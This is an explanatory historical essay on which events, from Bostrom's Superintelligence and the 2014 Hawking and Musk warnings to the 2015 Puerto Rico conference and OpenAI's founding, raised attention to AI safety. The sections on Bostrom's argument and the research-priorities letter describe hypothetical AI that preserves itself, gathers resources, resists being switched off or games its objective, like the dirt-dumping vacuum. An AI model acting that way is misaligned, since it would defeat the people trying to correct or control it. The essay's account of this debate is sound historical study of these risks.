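# Possible turning points for AI safety attention before ChatGPT: Superintelligence, Puerto Rico, AlphaGo and GPT-2

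## What would count as a turning point

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including harm that could follow if people lost control of it. For decades, few people outside science fiction and a handful of small institutes gave the subject much thought. By November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became an everyday topic of conversation, the field had large philanthropic backers, university centres and teams inside leading AI companies. Many people credit this change to a particular event, but they disagree about which one. Here, a turning point means an event that caused at least part of a lasting rise in attention.

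Four candidates come up most often. In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that greatly exceed the best human minds in practically every field. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk also gave public warnings about AI that year. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young non-profit, brought AI researchers together with people who worried about their work at a conference in Puerto Rico, and published an open letter. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, at the board game Go. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but at first held back the full version for fear of misuse. It published larger and larger versions until November, in what is called a staged release. A fifth position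 is that none of the four was a turning point and, in one version of the argument, that no event could serve as an alarm at all.

### The field in early 2014

The worry was around long before 2014. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion". He added that such a machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) classes most of what people wrote on the subject before 2000 as speculation. More rigorous argument followed in the 2000s. The question is therefore why more people began to listen.

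In early 2014, the people working on the problem were at a few small organisations. The oldest was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others had founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. It first aimed to build a friendly superintelligence and only later to reduce the risk of an unfriendly one. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, also lists the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and two newcomers from 2013, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Foundational Research Institute. The key early funders were Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who had both made their money in technology. Much of the discussion took place on blogs. The circle also overlapped with transhumanism, the movement that hopes to carry people beyond their biological limits, and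 this association probably hurt the subject's reputation among computer scientists.

The work was largely theoretical. Yudkowsky and Bostrom modelled an advanced AI as an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value by its own measure, and asked what such an agent would do with a badly chosen goal. Bostrom's best-known case, from 2003, is a machine whose only task is to make paperclips. It has reason to turn everything within reach into paperclips, including people, and to stop anyone who tries to interfere. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal would give a capable system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. Burden et al. question this reasoning because people are generally intelligent without obviously maximising anything, and it is unclear whether an advanced AI would be different. No system of the time was capable enough to test these ideas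 by experiment.

Mainstream AI researchers had already looked into the problem once. In 2008 their scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on long-term AI futures, chaired by AAAI president Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. Most of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

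Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions suggested that researchers tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and direct attention to shorter-term problems. But members saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could do technical work on how likely one was. The chairs themselves thought the parallel with 1975 was limited, because the biologists had met during a moratorium, with powerful new techniques already in use, whereas AI researchers openly found the pace of their own field somewhat disappointing.

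Selman's undated slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, describe a change of sentiment about five years later among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He recalled that the early warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. The main reason he gave for the change was that machine perception had begun to work, with computers starting to see and hear. He did not list any book or public warning among the reasons. This is one insider's impression, not a survey, but it is some evidence against crediting the events of 2014 and 2015 with the whole change among researchers. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the roots of that long-running Stanford project to the panel, so at least one new institution of 2014 had origins that predate all four candidates.

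### Whose attention, and to what

An event can persuade one audience without persuading another. In 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, which forecast that machine intelligence would soon transform human life, and by 2009 a film was forthcoming. Horvitz and Selman reported that some of the Asilomar panellists saw the book and the film as signs of growing urgency among non-experts. The experts doubted the forecast and planned some public education. Kurzweil had got the attention of both the public and AI researchers, but the researchers mainly wanted to correct him.

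Four audiences matter for the history of AI safety: the public, AI researchers, funders and governments. Public attention shows up in press coverage and opinion polls, researchers' attention in papers and career choices, funders' in grants, and governments' in hearings, strategies and laws. Attention need not change in all four at once. A private meeting of eighty scientists, for example, could change a research field without the public hearing of it.

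What people attend to also matters. They may take more interest in AI in general, including its uses, its profits and its effect on jobs. They may worry about misuse risk, the risk that people use an AI system to do harm, or about loss-of-control risk, the risk that capable systems act against human interests and nobody can stop or correct them. The Asilomar panel treated these two risks separately. Its members doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, but thought it wise to prepare for criminals and hostile governments who might build learning and reasoning into computer viruses, although the chairs knew of no such case yet. A claim that an event "put AI safety on the map" is hard to check without knowing which audience and which risk it refers to.

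### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon set out a theory of how events bring problems to governments' attention in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists may have worked out long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, the demands of interest groups and the party balance in government. Occasionally the three streams meet for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window, and advocates who have a proposal ready can then push it through.

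Problems often need a push before officials notice them. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes Kingdon's list of what can provide one: a crisis or disaster, "a powerful symbol that catches on", or a policymaker's personal experience. Kingdon called these focusing events. In *After Disaster* (1997), a book about earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, the political scientist Thomas Birkland made the idea narrower and easier to measure. He defined a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, the harm falls on a definable area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. He called it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

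The standard example is the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. Television showed oil-soaked wildlife in what viewers thought of as pristine wilderness. The accident broke a long deadlock in Congress over oil spills, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. School shootings in the United States get just as much attention but often change no policy because, as DeLeo and colleagues explain, rival camps fill the debate with their own versions of the problem. An issue can also gain attention without a sudden event. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense, since experts had expected a pandemic and its harms unfolded over months, yet it had a profound effect on the press and on Congress. Kingdon's account also includes indicators, the statistics that slowly make a problem visible. Anyone who thinks that steady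 progress in AI persuaded people, rather than any single event, is in effect crediting indicators.

The AI candidates are a poor match for the disasters from which Birkland built his definition. None of them injured anyone, and all of them were planned. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) defines a focusing event as an unexpected event outside the control of the main actors. That rules out a protest rally and seems to rule out the Puerto Rico conference, whose organisers chose the date, the guests and the message. A book's readers come to it over months and years, so officials and the public do not discover the problem together. AlphaGo's match comes closer, since the result was uncertain and a large audience saw it at once. But the match showed a skill, and viewers had to work out for themselves whether that skill was dangerous. The GPT-2 announcement did point to a possible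 harm, though the claim rested on the word of the company that had built the model.

They look more like Kingdon's symbols. His example was the CAT scanner, an expensive imaging machine that came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. He thought such symbols catch on because they capture something people already sense vaguely, so they reinforce a process that is under way more than they start one. Birkland would drop symbols from the definition because they have no clear time and place. If *Superintelligence* or AlphaGo worked as a symbol, it may have given a name and a picture to an unease that advances in machine learning were producing anyway.

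Kingdon and Birkland were also writing about governments. Their theory explains little about why a graduate student changes subject or a donor gives money, and a book or a closed conference might be enough to prompt either.

### Five tests

Calling an event a turning point makes a claim about what it caused. A focusing event can move an issue up the agenda for only a month, so it isn't necessarily a turning point. Five tests help distinguish the two.

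First, attention has to rise faster after the event than it did before. In their study of epidemics, DeLeo and colleagues counted *New York Times* stories and entries in the *Congressional Record* by quarter, and quarterly counts are about right for AI too. *Superintelligence* came out only six months before the Puerto Rico conference, so a rise in yearly totals between 2013 and 2015 could be due to either. Other events in the same year also make yearly totals hard to interpret. For 2016, the year of AlphaGo's victory, *Timeline of AI safety* lists the influential paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the decision of the foundation Open Philanthropy to make AI safety a focus area, and the Obama administration's efforts to understand the subject.

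A second kind of evidence is testimony from people who changed their minds. They can say what persuaded them, which a count of articles can't show. Statements from the time deserve more trust than memories, and the organisers of an event are not the best judges of its importance. Even honest testimony has a bias, because people remember the book that gave them the argument but may forget the series of technical results that made them willing to read it.

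The hardest test is to establish what would have happened without the event. For the *Exxon Valdez*, the long deadlock gives a fair answer, because it shows what Congress did in the absence of a great spill. AI had no comparable lull. Deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was improving quickly from 2012, and Burden et al. credit it jointly with *Superintelligence* for drawing talent and money into the field. The book could still have caused part of the rise in attention, since an event can speed up an existing trend, as Birkland allows. But the claim would then be only about how much sooner the attention came, or how much more of it there was.

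Persistence is easier to observe but harder to attribute to one event. The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how the "alarmed discovery" of a problem gives way to boredom once people see what a solution would require of them. Birkland looks for an event's effects over the following two years, though he grants that some fade much faster and others last much longer. The Puerto Rico conference and AlphaGo both came within two years of the publication of *Superintelligence*, so any attention that lasted until mid-2016 may have done so because of them. An institute, a grant programme or a law that resulted from the attention is a better sign of a turning point, because founders and legislators usually record why they acted.

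Finally, the attention has to go to safety, since general excitement about AI may just as well bring money for building it faster. Coverage of loss of control needs checking too, because it can either raise concern or play it down. For example, the Asilomar panellists spent months on the question and then proposed calming people down.

These tests do not carry equal weight. If an audience's attention did not rise after an event, the event was not a turning point for that audience, even if people remember it as one. Testimony alone cannot establish a turning point, but where the timing fits, it can show how the event raised attention. An event that passes all five tests for AI researchers and none for governments was a turning point only for AI researchers.

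## The 2014 book and the warnings by Hawking and Musk

Between May 2014 and January 2015, several famous people warned publicly that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and Nick Bostrom published a book that set out the reasons. Those who regard this as the turning point argue that the worry had until then lacked both a respectable statement and well-known advocates. As a practical effect, they can also cite the founding of OpenAI in December 2015 by a group that included two of the book's admirers, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

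Bostrom's own university, Oxford, submitted *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance* to the British exercise that grades university research. The submission credits *Superintelligence* with sparking a worldwide debate about unsafe AI. The grades affect a university's funding, so Oxford had a reason to present the effects as large. It puts the book's online audience at over seven million, but that figure matches the combined views of a single talk by Bostrom on two websites up to October 2020, and many of those views may date from years after 2014. Sales of over 250,000 copies are better evidence of interest, though they also cover several years. *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), records that the book became a *New York Times* best-seller in 2014.

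### The sequence of warnings

The first warning came before the book, on 1 May 2014, when the *Independent*, a British newspaper, published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). Stephen Hawking wrote it with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook; Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who co-founded FLI that year; and Frank Wilczek, who had won a Nobel prize in physics. They used a new Hollywood film to introduce the subject, and wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They wrote that its effects would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could control it at all. They compared the situation to aliens announcing that they would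 arrive in a few decades, and argued that people would not simply wait. Yet they could name only four non-profit institutes, including MIRI and Bostrom's, that did serious research on the problem.

*Superintelligence* followed in July. On 3 August Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014) reproduces a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that humans were not merely the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) reports that Musk wrote after reading the book, which would not go on sale in the United States until 1 September. *Elon Musk warns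 of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, adds that press reports about the tweet mentioned how few research centres worked on the problem and named two of them.

Musk went further at an MIT symposium on 24 October. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) reported that he called AI potentially the biggest existential threat to mankind. He also asked for regulatory oversight. Hawking spoke again on 2 December, when the BBC asked him about new software that helped him communicate by predicting his words. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He thought it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that people, limited by slow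 biological evolution, would be unable to compete.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates joined them in expressing concern on 28 January 2015, in a Reddit question-and-answer session. According to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015), he expected machines first to do many jobs without being superintelligent, and to become a concern a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. A week earlier, he had said he did not want to stop or slow the technology. Gates also recommended *Superintelligence*, but his remarks are weaker evidence for the book's influence than the earlier ones because they came after the Puerto Rico conference and Musk's $10 million donation for safety research.

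These people did not reach their views independently. Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* describes Gates, Hawking and Musk as all responding to an initiative by Tegmark. That oversimplifies Musk's case, since his first message recommended Bostrom, but the connections were close. The University of Cambridge (2014) listed Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as advisers to CSER, and Bostrom sat on its board. Musk and Hawking advised Tegmark's institute. Counting their views as independent judgements would have overestimated the agreement among experts.

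Hawking and his co-authors had published their warning without the help of *Superintelligence*, and would probably have repeated it if Bostrom had never finished the book. The book more plausibly influenced Musk, who named it, but he was already following the field, and it may have sharpened a worry he already had. He had earlier invested in Vicarious, a company that hoped to match human vision and language, according to the International Business Times' *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence 'Potentially More Dangerous Than Nukes'*. In October he explained that he made such investments to keep an eye on developments, Silicon UK reported. He had also recommended *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 book on AI risk by the journalist James Barrat, as The Christian Science Monitor noted.

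### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom opens the book with an unfinished fable in which a flock of sparrows decides to raise an owl to protect and advise them. Finding an egg seems so hard that they put off learning how to tame owls until they have one. Bostrom thinks AI researchers are in much the same position, and he argues for this in five steps, which Brundage (2015) traces in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*. Miles Brundage wrote the review before he took a job at Bostrom's institute in 2016.

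Bostrom begins with the routes to an intellect far beyond the human level, including copies of human brains running on fast computers, genetic enhancement, links between brains and machines, and large networks of people and computers. He considers AI the most plausible route. Engineers can copy and edit software and give it more memory and processing power, whereas the skull limits the size of a brain. He concludes from surveys of experts that machines have a fairly sizeable chance of reaching human level by the middle of the century, and some chance of doing so much sooner or much later.

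The next step is the takeoff, the passage from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Bostrom defines the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of increase in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving the system further. At first the developers supply the effort. At what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than they do, and from then on every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly, and if recalcitrance rises faster, growth slows. Bostrom does not rule out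 a slow takeoff, but he takes seriously a fast or moderate one, in which a single project could get so far ahead of its rivals that it could impose its goals on the world.

Brundage cites three critics of this step. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many tasks using many separate mental tools. If so, there is no single place to improve it, and no one project should be able to outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who analysed the book chapter by chapter, found surprisingly little evidence that more money for a technology reliably makes it advance faster, which casts doubt on the link between effort and progress. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, suspected that research might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which in Bostrom's terms means that recalcitrance would rise too steeply for an explosion. Bengio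 also admitted that nobody knew enough to offer more than informed guesses, and Brundage agreed that Bostrom had not settled the matter.

Bostrom then turns to the goals of a superintelligent system. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals, which does not determine what the goals are, so a machine would not become kind merely by becoming more intelligent. Brundage gives the example of a being as clever as Einstein whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. A human like this would be very strange, but the combination is not contradictory.

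Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that most agents would share certain intermediate goals as means to their final goals. These include self-preservation and acquiring resources, which Omohundro had already described, as well as keeping their final goals unchanged, improving their own thinking and developing better technology. An AI pursuing these goals could be dangerous without malice, as in the paperclip example.

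The last step is the control problem, or how to make a superintelligent system do what people actually want. Bostrom compares such a system to the genies of fairy tales, who grant what someone asked for rather than what they meant. His colleague Stuart Armstrong imagined a machine that was told to keep people safe and happy, and sealed them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Bostrom thinks the obvious precautions fail too. An "oracle" that only answers questions might still contain processes that pursue goals, and might act on the world to find its answer. He fears that control will take longer to solve than AI itself, and that people may not be alarmed by steady progress until the last moment. He sees the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein as small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, so a machine might pass through the human range quickly.

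The two claims about goals would still hold if Hanson were right about the takeoff, but the danger would be easier to manage. If years passed between a somewhat dangerous system and an uncontrollable one, people could find a badly chosen goal and correct it, which they probably could not do in weeks. Bostrom's claim that humanity has only one chance therefore depends on a fast takeoff, but his claim that a capable machine with the wrong goal would be harmful does not.

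### Why the book reached new readers

Little of this was new in 2014, since Good and Omohundro had published central parts of it years before. Khatchadourian thinks Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academia. According to Brundage, readers previously had to piece the subject together from conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and books by journalists. Bostrom gave them a single work, from Oxford University Press, that was clearer and more complete.

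Bostrom's reputation and tone also helped. He told Khatchadourian that cranks and science fiction had long dominated the subject, and that serious academics had avoided it for fear of being confused with them. So he wrote cautiously, saying early in the book that many of its points are probably wrong and spending most of it drawing distinctions and testing solutions. A sceptical reader could accept that the problem deserved research without accepting any date or prediction of doom. Bostrom was mainly arguing against the opposite view, that future risks from AI needed no attention yet, which he called the "null hypothesis". The moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit, who had no stake in AI, treated the book as important.

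But the book's success may also have depended on its timing. Khatchadourian suggests that it drew a strong response because AI had recently made striking advances. Selman gave a similar explanation for the change of mood among AI researchers. Nobody can tell how the same book would have done in 2004. At most, its readers' reactions show that good arguments and visible progress together persuaded people whom the arguments alone had not.

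### From the book to OpenAI

Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He described Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic. Like Bostrom, he argued that a machine would not need to be evil to be dangerous, because most goals could make use of resources that people need. He compared this to washing one's hands, which kills bacteria without any ill will towards them. His second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, argued for regulation. Altman did not write that the book had changed his mind, so his praise is better evidence that he had absorbed its arguments than that it had changed his views.

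Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its founding mission, and the case made the founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. In June he suggested that the project should build the first general AI and treat safety as a first-class requirement. He wanted a board of five, including Musk and Gates, to decide how to use the technology, and Musk agreed to everything.

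By November the planned bylaws required the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, according to an email from Altman to Musk that OpenAI (2024) published in its own defence. Musk wanted a public commitment of $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015.

The 2015 emails that came out in 2024 do not mention Bostrom or his book. They are mostly about Google, which had bought DeepMind in early 2014, and about structure, money and hiring. Fortune (2026) reported that at the trial in April 2026 Musk traced the whole story of OpenAI to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", someone who favours his own species, when they disagreed about AI. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, before the book appeared.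 The emails deserve more trust than Musk's testimony, which he gave as a party to a lawsuit about events more than ten years old, but they also put the fear of Google at the centre. The verdict does not help to decide between the explanations. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports that the jury found in May that Musk had sued too late, and that he vowed to appeal.

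The founders seem to have started OpenAI because they believed advanced AI could be catastrophic and did not trust Google to build it. The book supported both men's belief in the danger, though they may have held it already. Their distrust of Google came from the business they were in. Without the book, OpenAI might have started later or talked less about safety, but the rivalry with Google would still have existed.

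### The charge that the warnings sped up the race

Some critics think the warnings made the danger worse. Musk and Altman were afraid of a powerful AI in the wrong hands, and responded by starting another laboratory to build one. Their emails support much of this charge, because they show both men acting as if they were in a race with DeepMind. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was planning large counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that OpenAI must do whatever it took to hire the best people. He urged the team to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that leading researchers would notice.

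The founders' remedy was also a poor fit for Bostrom's problem. According to Elektor's *OpenAI: Taming Superintelligence by Sharing It*, Altman said at the launch that AI should make individuals more powerful and be freely available to everyone, not belong to one entity far stronger than any human. This addressed who should control AI, but Bostrom was mainly asking whether anyone could. Six days later, the blog Slate Star Codex raised this difficulty in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), using Bostrom's idea of a sudden takeoff. It argued that if a machine could go from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability in a month, sharing the research might hand the first superintelligence to someone careless.

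In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court records sent Musk the post and told him that openness might increase the risk. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, replied to Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they came closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit, and that they could keep the science to themselves, though sharing it helped with recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". The founders had privately accepted part of the argument against their public plan within a month of the launch.

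It is much harder to say how far the warnings changed the speed of AI as a whole. Google had bought DeepMind, reportedly for half a billion dollars, before Bostrom's book came out. Khatchadourian described an arms race among the largest technology companies in November 2015, before OpenAI existed, and IBM had committed more than a billion dollars to its own AI system. The race would have started without Bostrom or Musk. But the warnings brought Musk's money and some excellent researchers into it, and the company they created, OpenAI, later released GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The charge is convincing as an account of how one important competitor came into being, but it claims too much as an explanation of the whole race.

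Bostrom had seen the problem himself and wanted AI projects to cooperate. He proposed a "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders adopted very similar language. Brundage had complained that Bostrom did not explain how to get competing companies to cooperate, and the founders did not find a way either.

### Objections from AI researchers

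The warnings irritated many AI researchers. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford called it ridiculous to discuss such things so early. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher and a member of the earlier AAAI panel, said he did not worry about it for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Rollo Carpenter, creator of a well-known chatbot, told the BBC that people would stay in charge of the technology for a fairly long time.

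These are mostly claims about time, as Etzioni acknowledged. He accepted that the field would one day have to face profound questions, but said that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. Brundage answered that such critics had missed the point, because Bostrom's argument did not depend on AI being close. If making AI safe would take decades, researchers had reason to start even when the machines were decades away. The comparison with Mars also leaves out the effort people were making to build AI. Russell pointed out to Khatchadourian that companies were spending billions of dollars on the missing breakthroughs.

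Russell also distrusted confident forecasts. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows only that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, and just as many predicted breakthroughs never came. A similar case soon followed in AI. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio estimated that machines would need at least another twenty years of basic research before they could describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that it only associated words with objects and did not understand the images.

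Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, objected to having the debate at all. He thought it was really about religion, with people using an end-of-days story to cope with being human. This partly fit the movement's origins, since Bostrom came out of transhumanism and had paid a company to freeze his body at death in the hope of being revived. But people's motives for making an argument do not show where it goes wrong, and Russell said that as far as he knew, nobody had proved that the problems Bostrom described were not real. Bostrom (2015) complained in *A Difficult Topic* that people formed opinions too quickly and reached for familiar science fiction clichés.

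The speakers' lack of expertise in AI was a more serious difficulty. Hawking was a physicist, Musk an entrepreneur and Bostrom a philosopher, while, as Khatchadourian observed, the people who saw no problem tended to work in AI. Technical knowledge matters for judging how soon a machine might reach human level and how quickly it could improve after that. It matters less for the claim that a capable machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous, which philosophers are well able to examine. Russell, who co-wrote the first warning, was also a leading AI researcher whose textbook was used by students around the world, so the worry was not limited to outsiders. Some deep learning researchers discounted him nevertheless, because they associated him with an older style of AI.

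Other experts shared part of the concern without joining the campaign. At a 2015 Royal Society meeting in London, Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning who worked at Google, told Bostrom that he did not expect AI before 2070. He thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Khatchadourian asked whether anyone could control it, Hinton replied that less intelligent things did not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. He said he carried on with his research because the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

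Khatchadourian found that a growing number of researchers thought the long-term questions might be worth addressing, but that Bostrom's book had helped to polarise the debate, which made it difficult to take a middle position in public. Most were more concerned with privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. Bostrom feared that these nearer problems would draw attention away from the longer-term ones, though he acknowledged that they might help to bring the two groups together.

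## The 2015 Puerto Rico conference and open letter

FLI tried to bring the two sides of this debate together at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, which about 80 people attended from 2 to 5 January 2015. Six days later, it published an open letter on AI research. In July, Nate Soares, who led MIRI, wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* that, as far as he could tell, "the turning point occurred in January 2015" at the conference. He had arrived expecting to argue with people who saw no serious risk in superintelligent machines, but he found that they quickly agreed that hard problems lay ahead and wanted to work on them together.

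As evidence, Soares said that in July 2014 fewer than five people worked full-time on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A year later, AAAI had held its first workshop on safety and ethics, and two of the main AI conferences had scheduled sessions on safety for the first time. Stuart Russell and Bart Selman had become advisers to MIRI. Soares expected that some people would one day call Puerto Rico the birthplace of the field.

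The conference may have been a more important turning point than *Superintelligence* because it reached AI researchers. Bostrom and Musk had drawn the attention of the public and some entrepreneurs, but the technical work needed researchers, and many of them found the warnings irritating. If the conference made it acceptable for them to work on safety, it removed an obstacle that more publicity might have made worse.

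### How the organisers made the subject respectable

Max Tegmark, who hosted the meeting, recalled it in *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast *The Last Invention*. He said that people such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been voicing concerns from outside the field, while researchers inside it either ignored the subject or feared the complaints would harm their funding. The two groups seldom talked, so each thought the other crazy or reckless. Tegmark's invitation paired a picture of a man digging his car out of the snow with one of the hotel's beach.

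Researchers risked their reputations by attending, and much of the conference's design protected them. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). They called this Chatham House Rules, after the London institute known for such confidentiality. Researchers could therefore speculate about superintelligence without their remarks appearing in sensational news stories.

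The scientific organising committee also helped, because researchers could see that their own colleagues supported the event. It included DeepMind's three founders, Google's research director Peter Norvig, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel. Nobody from MIRI or Bostrom's institute was on it.

The organisers left the most contentious subject until late. The first day was mostly about law, economics and jobs. On Sunday morning the speakers discussed how and when human-level AI might arrive, and left questions about machines' goals for the afternoon. The session on the intelligence explosion began at four o'clock, with Bostrom, Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Selman, who had doubts, as speakers. On both days the organisers set aside more than two hours after lunch for conversation on the beach. Tegmark told Khatchadourian of The New Yorker that someone had advised him to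 put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but that by Bostrom's session people were ready to listen to each other.

Most of the testimony that this worked comes from the hosts and from people who were already worried. In 2025 Tegmark recalled that much of the taboo disappeared once researchers realised that safety work could mean technical papers and not just calls to stop. Selman is a more useful witness because he doubted the danger. About ten days after the meeting, he told Popular Science (*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, 2015) that AI taking over was "not that big of a worry for us", and that studying the possibility was a job for a few people. Yet by July he was advising MIRI, which worked on little besides that possibility. Unless he changed his mind in between, he still thought the danger remote but had come to see the work as legitimate,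 as the organisers wanted.

### What the letter and its attachment asked for

The open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, has four paragraphs. The first two describe progress in the field and its possible benefits, which might include an end to disease and poverty. The third recommends more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The last calls this research important and timely. The nearest thing to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The letter contains no mention of superintelligence or extinction, and no call for a slowdown or regulation.

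In a document attached to the letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) listed research questions after taking comments from many of the attendees. The short-term half covers unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and four kinds of technical work. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. Validity means making sure that a system that meets them does not also do something nobody wanted. Security means keeping outsiders from manipulating the system, and control means that people can still step in once it is running.

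A robot vacuum cleaner shows why verification is not enough. Suppose its designers tell it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container. Its best plan is to keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Proving that the robot meets its requirement would not help, because the designers should have required a clean floor instead. Bostrom's genies illustrate the same problem, but a reader can accept the vacuum cleaner example without believing in superintelligence.

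The long-term half applies the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks. It argues that a modest research budget is justified if the chance of building such systems is not negligible, just as homeowners sensibly insure against fires that will probably never happen. It then sets out several problems that MIRI and Bostrom had been studying, including how a system that rewrites its own code could be sure that the new version is still safe, and how a machine could learn human values that nobody can write down in full. It also calls for research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist when people switched them off.

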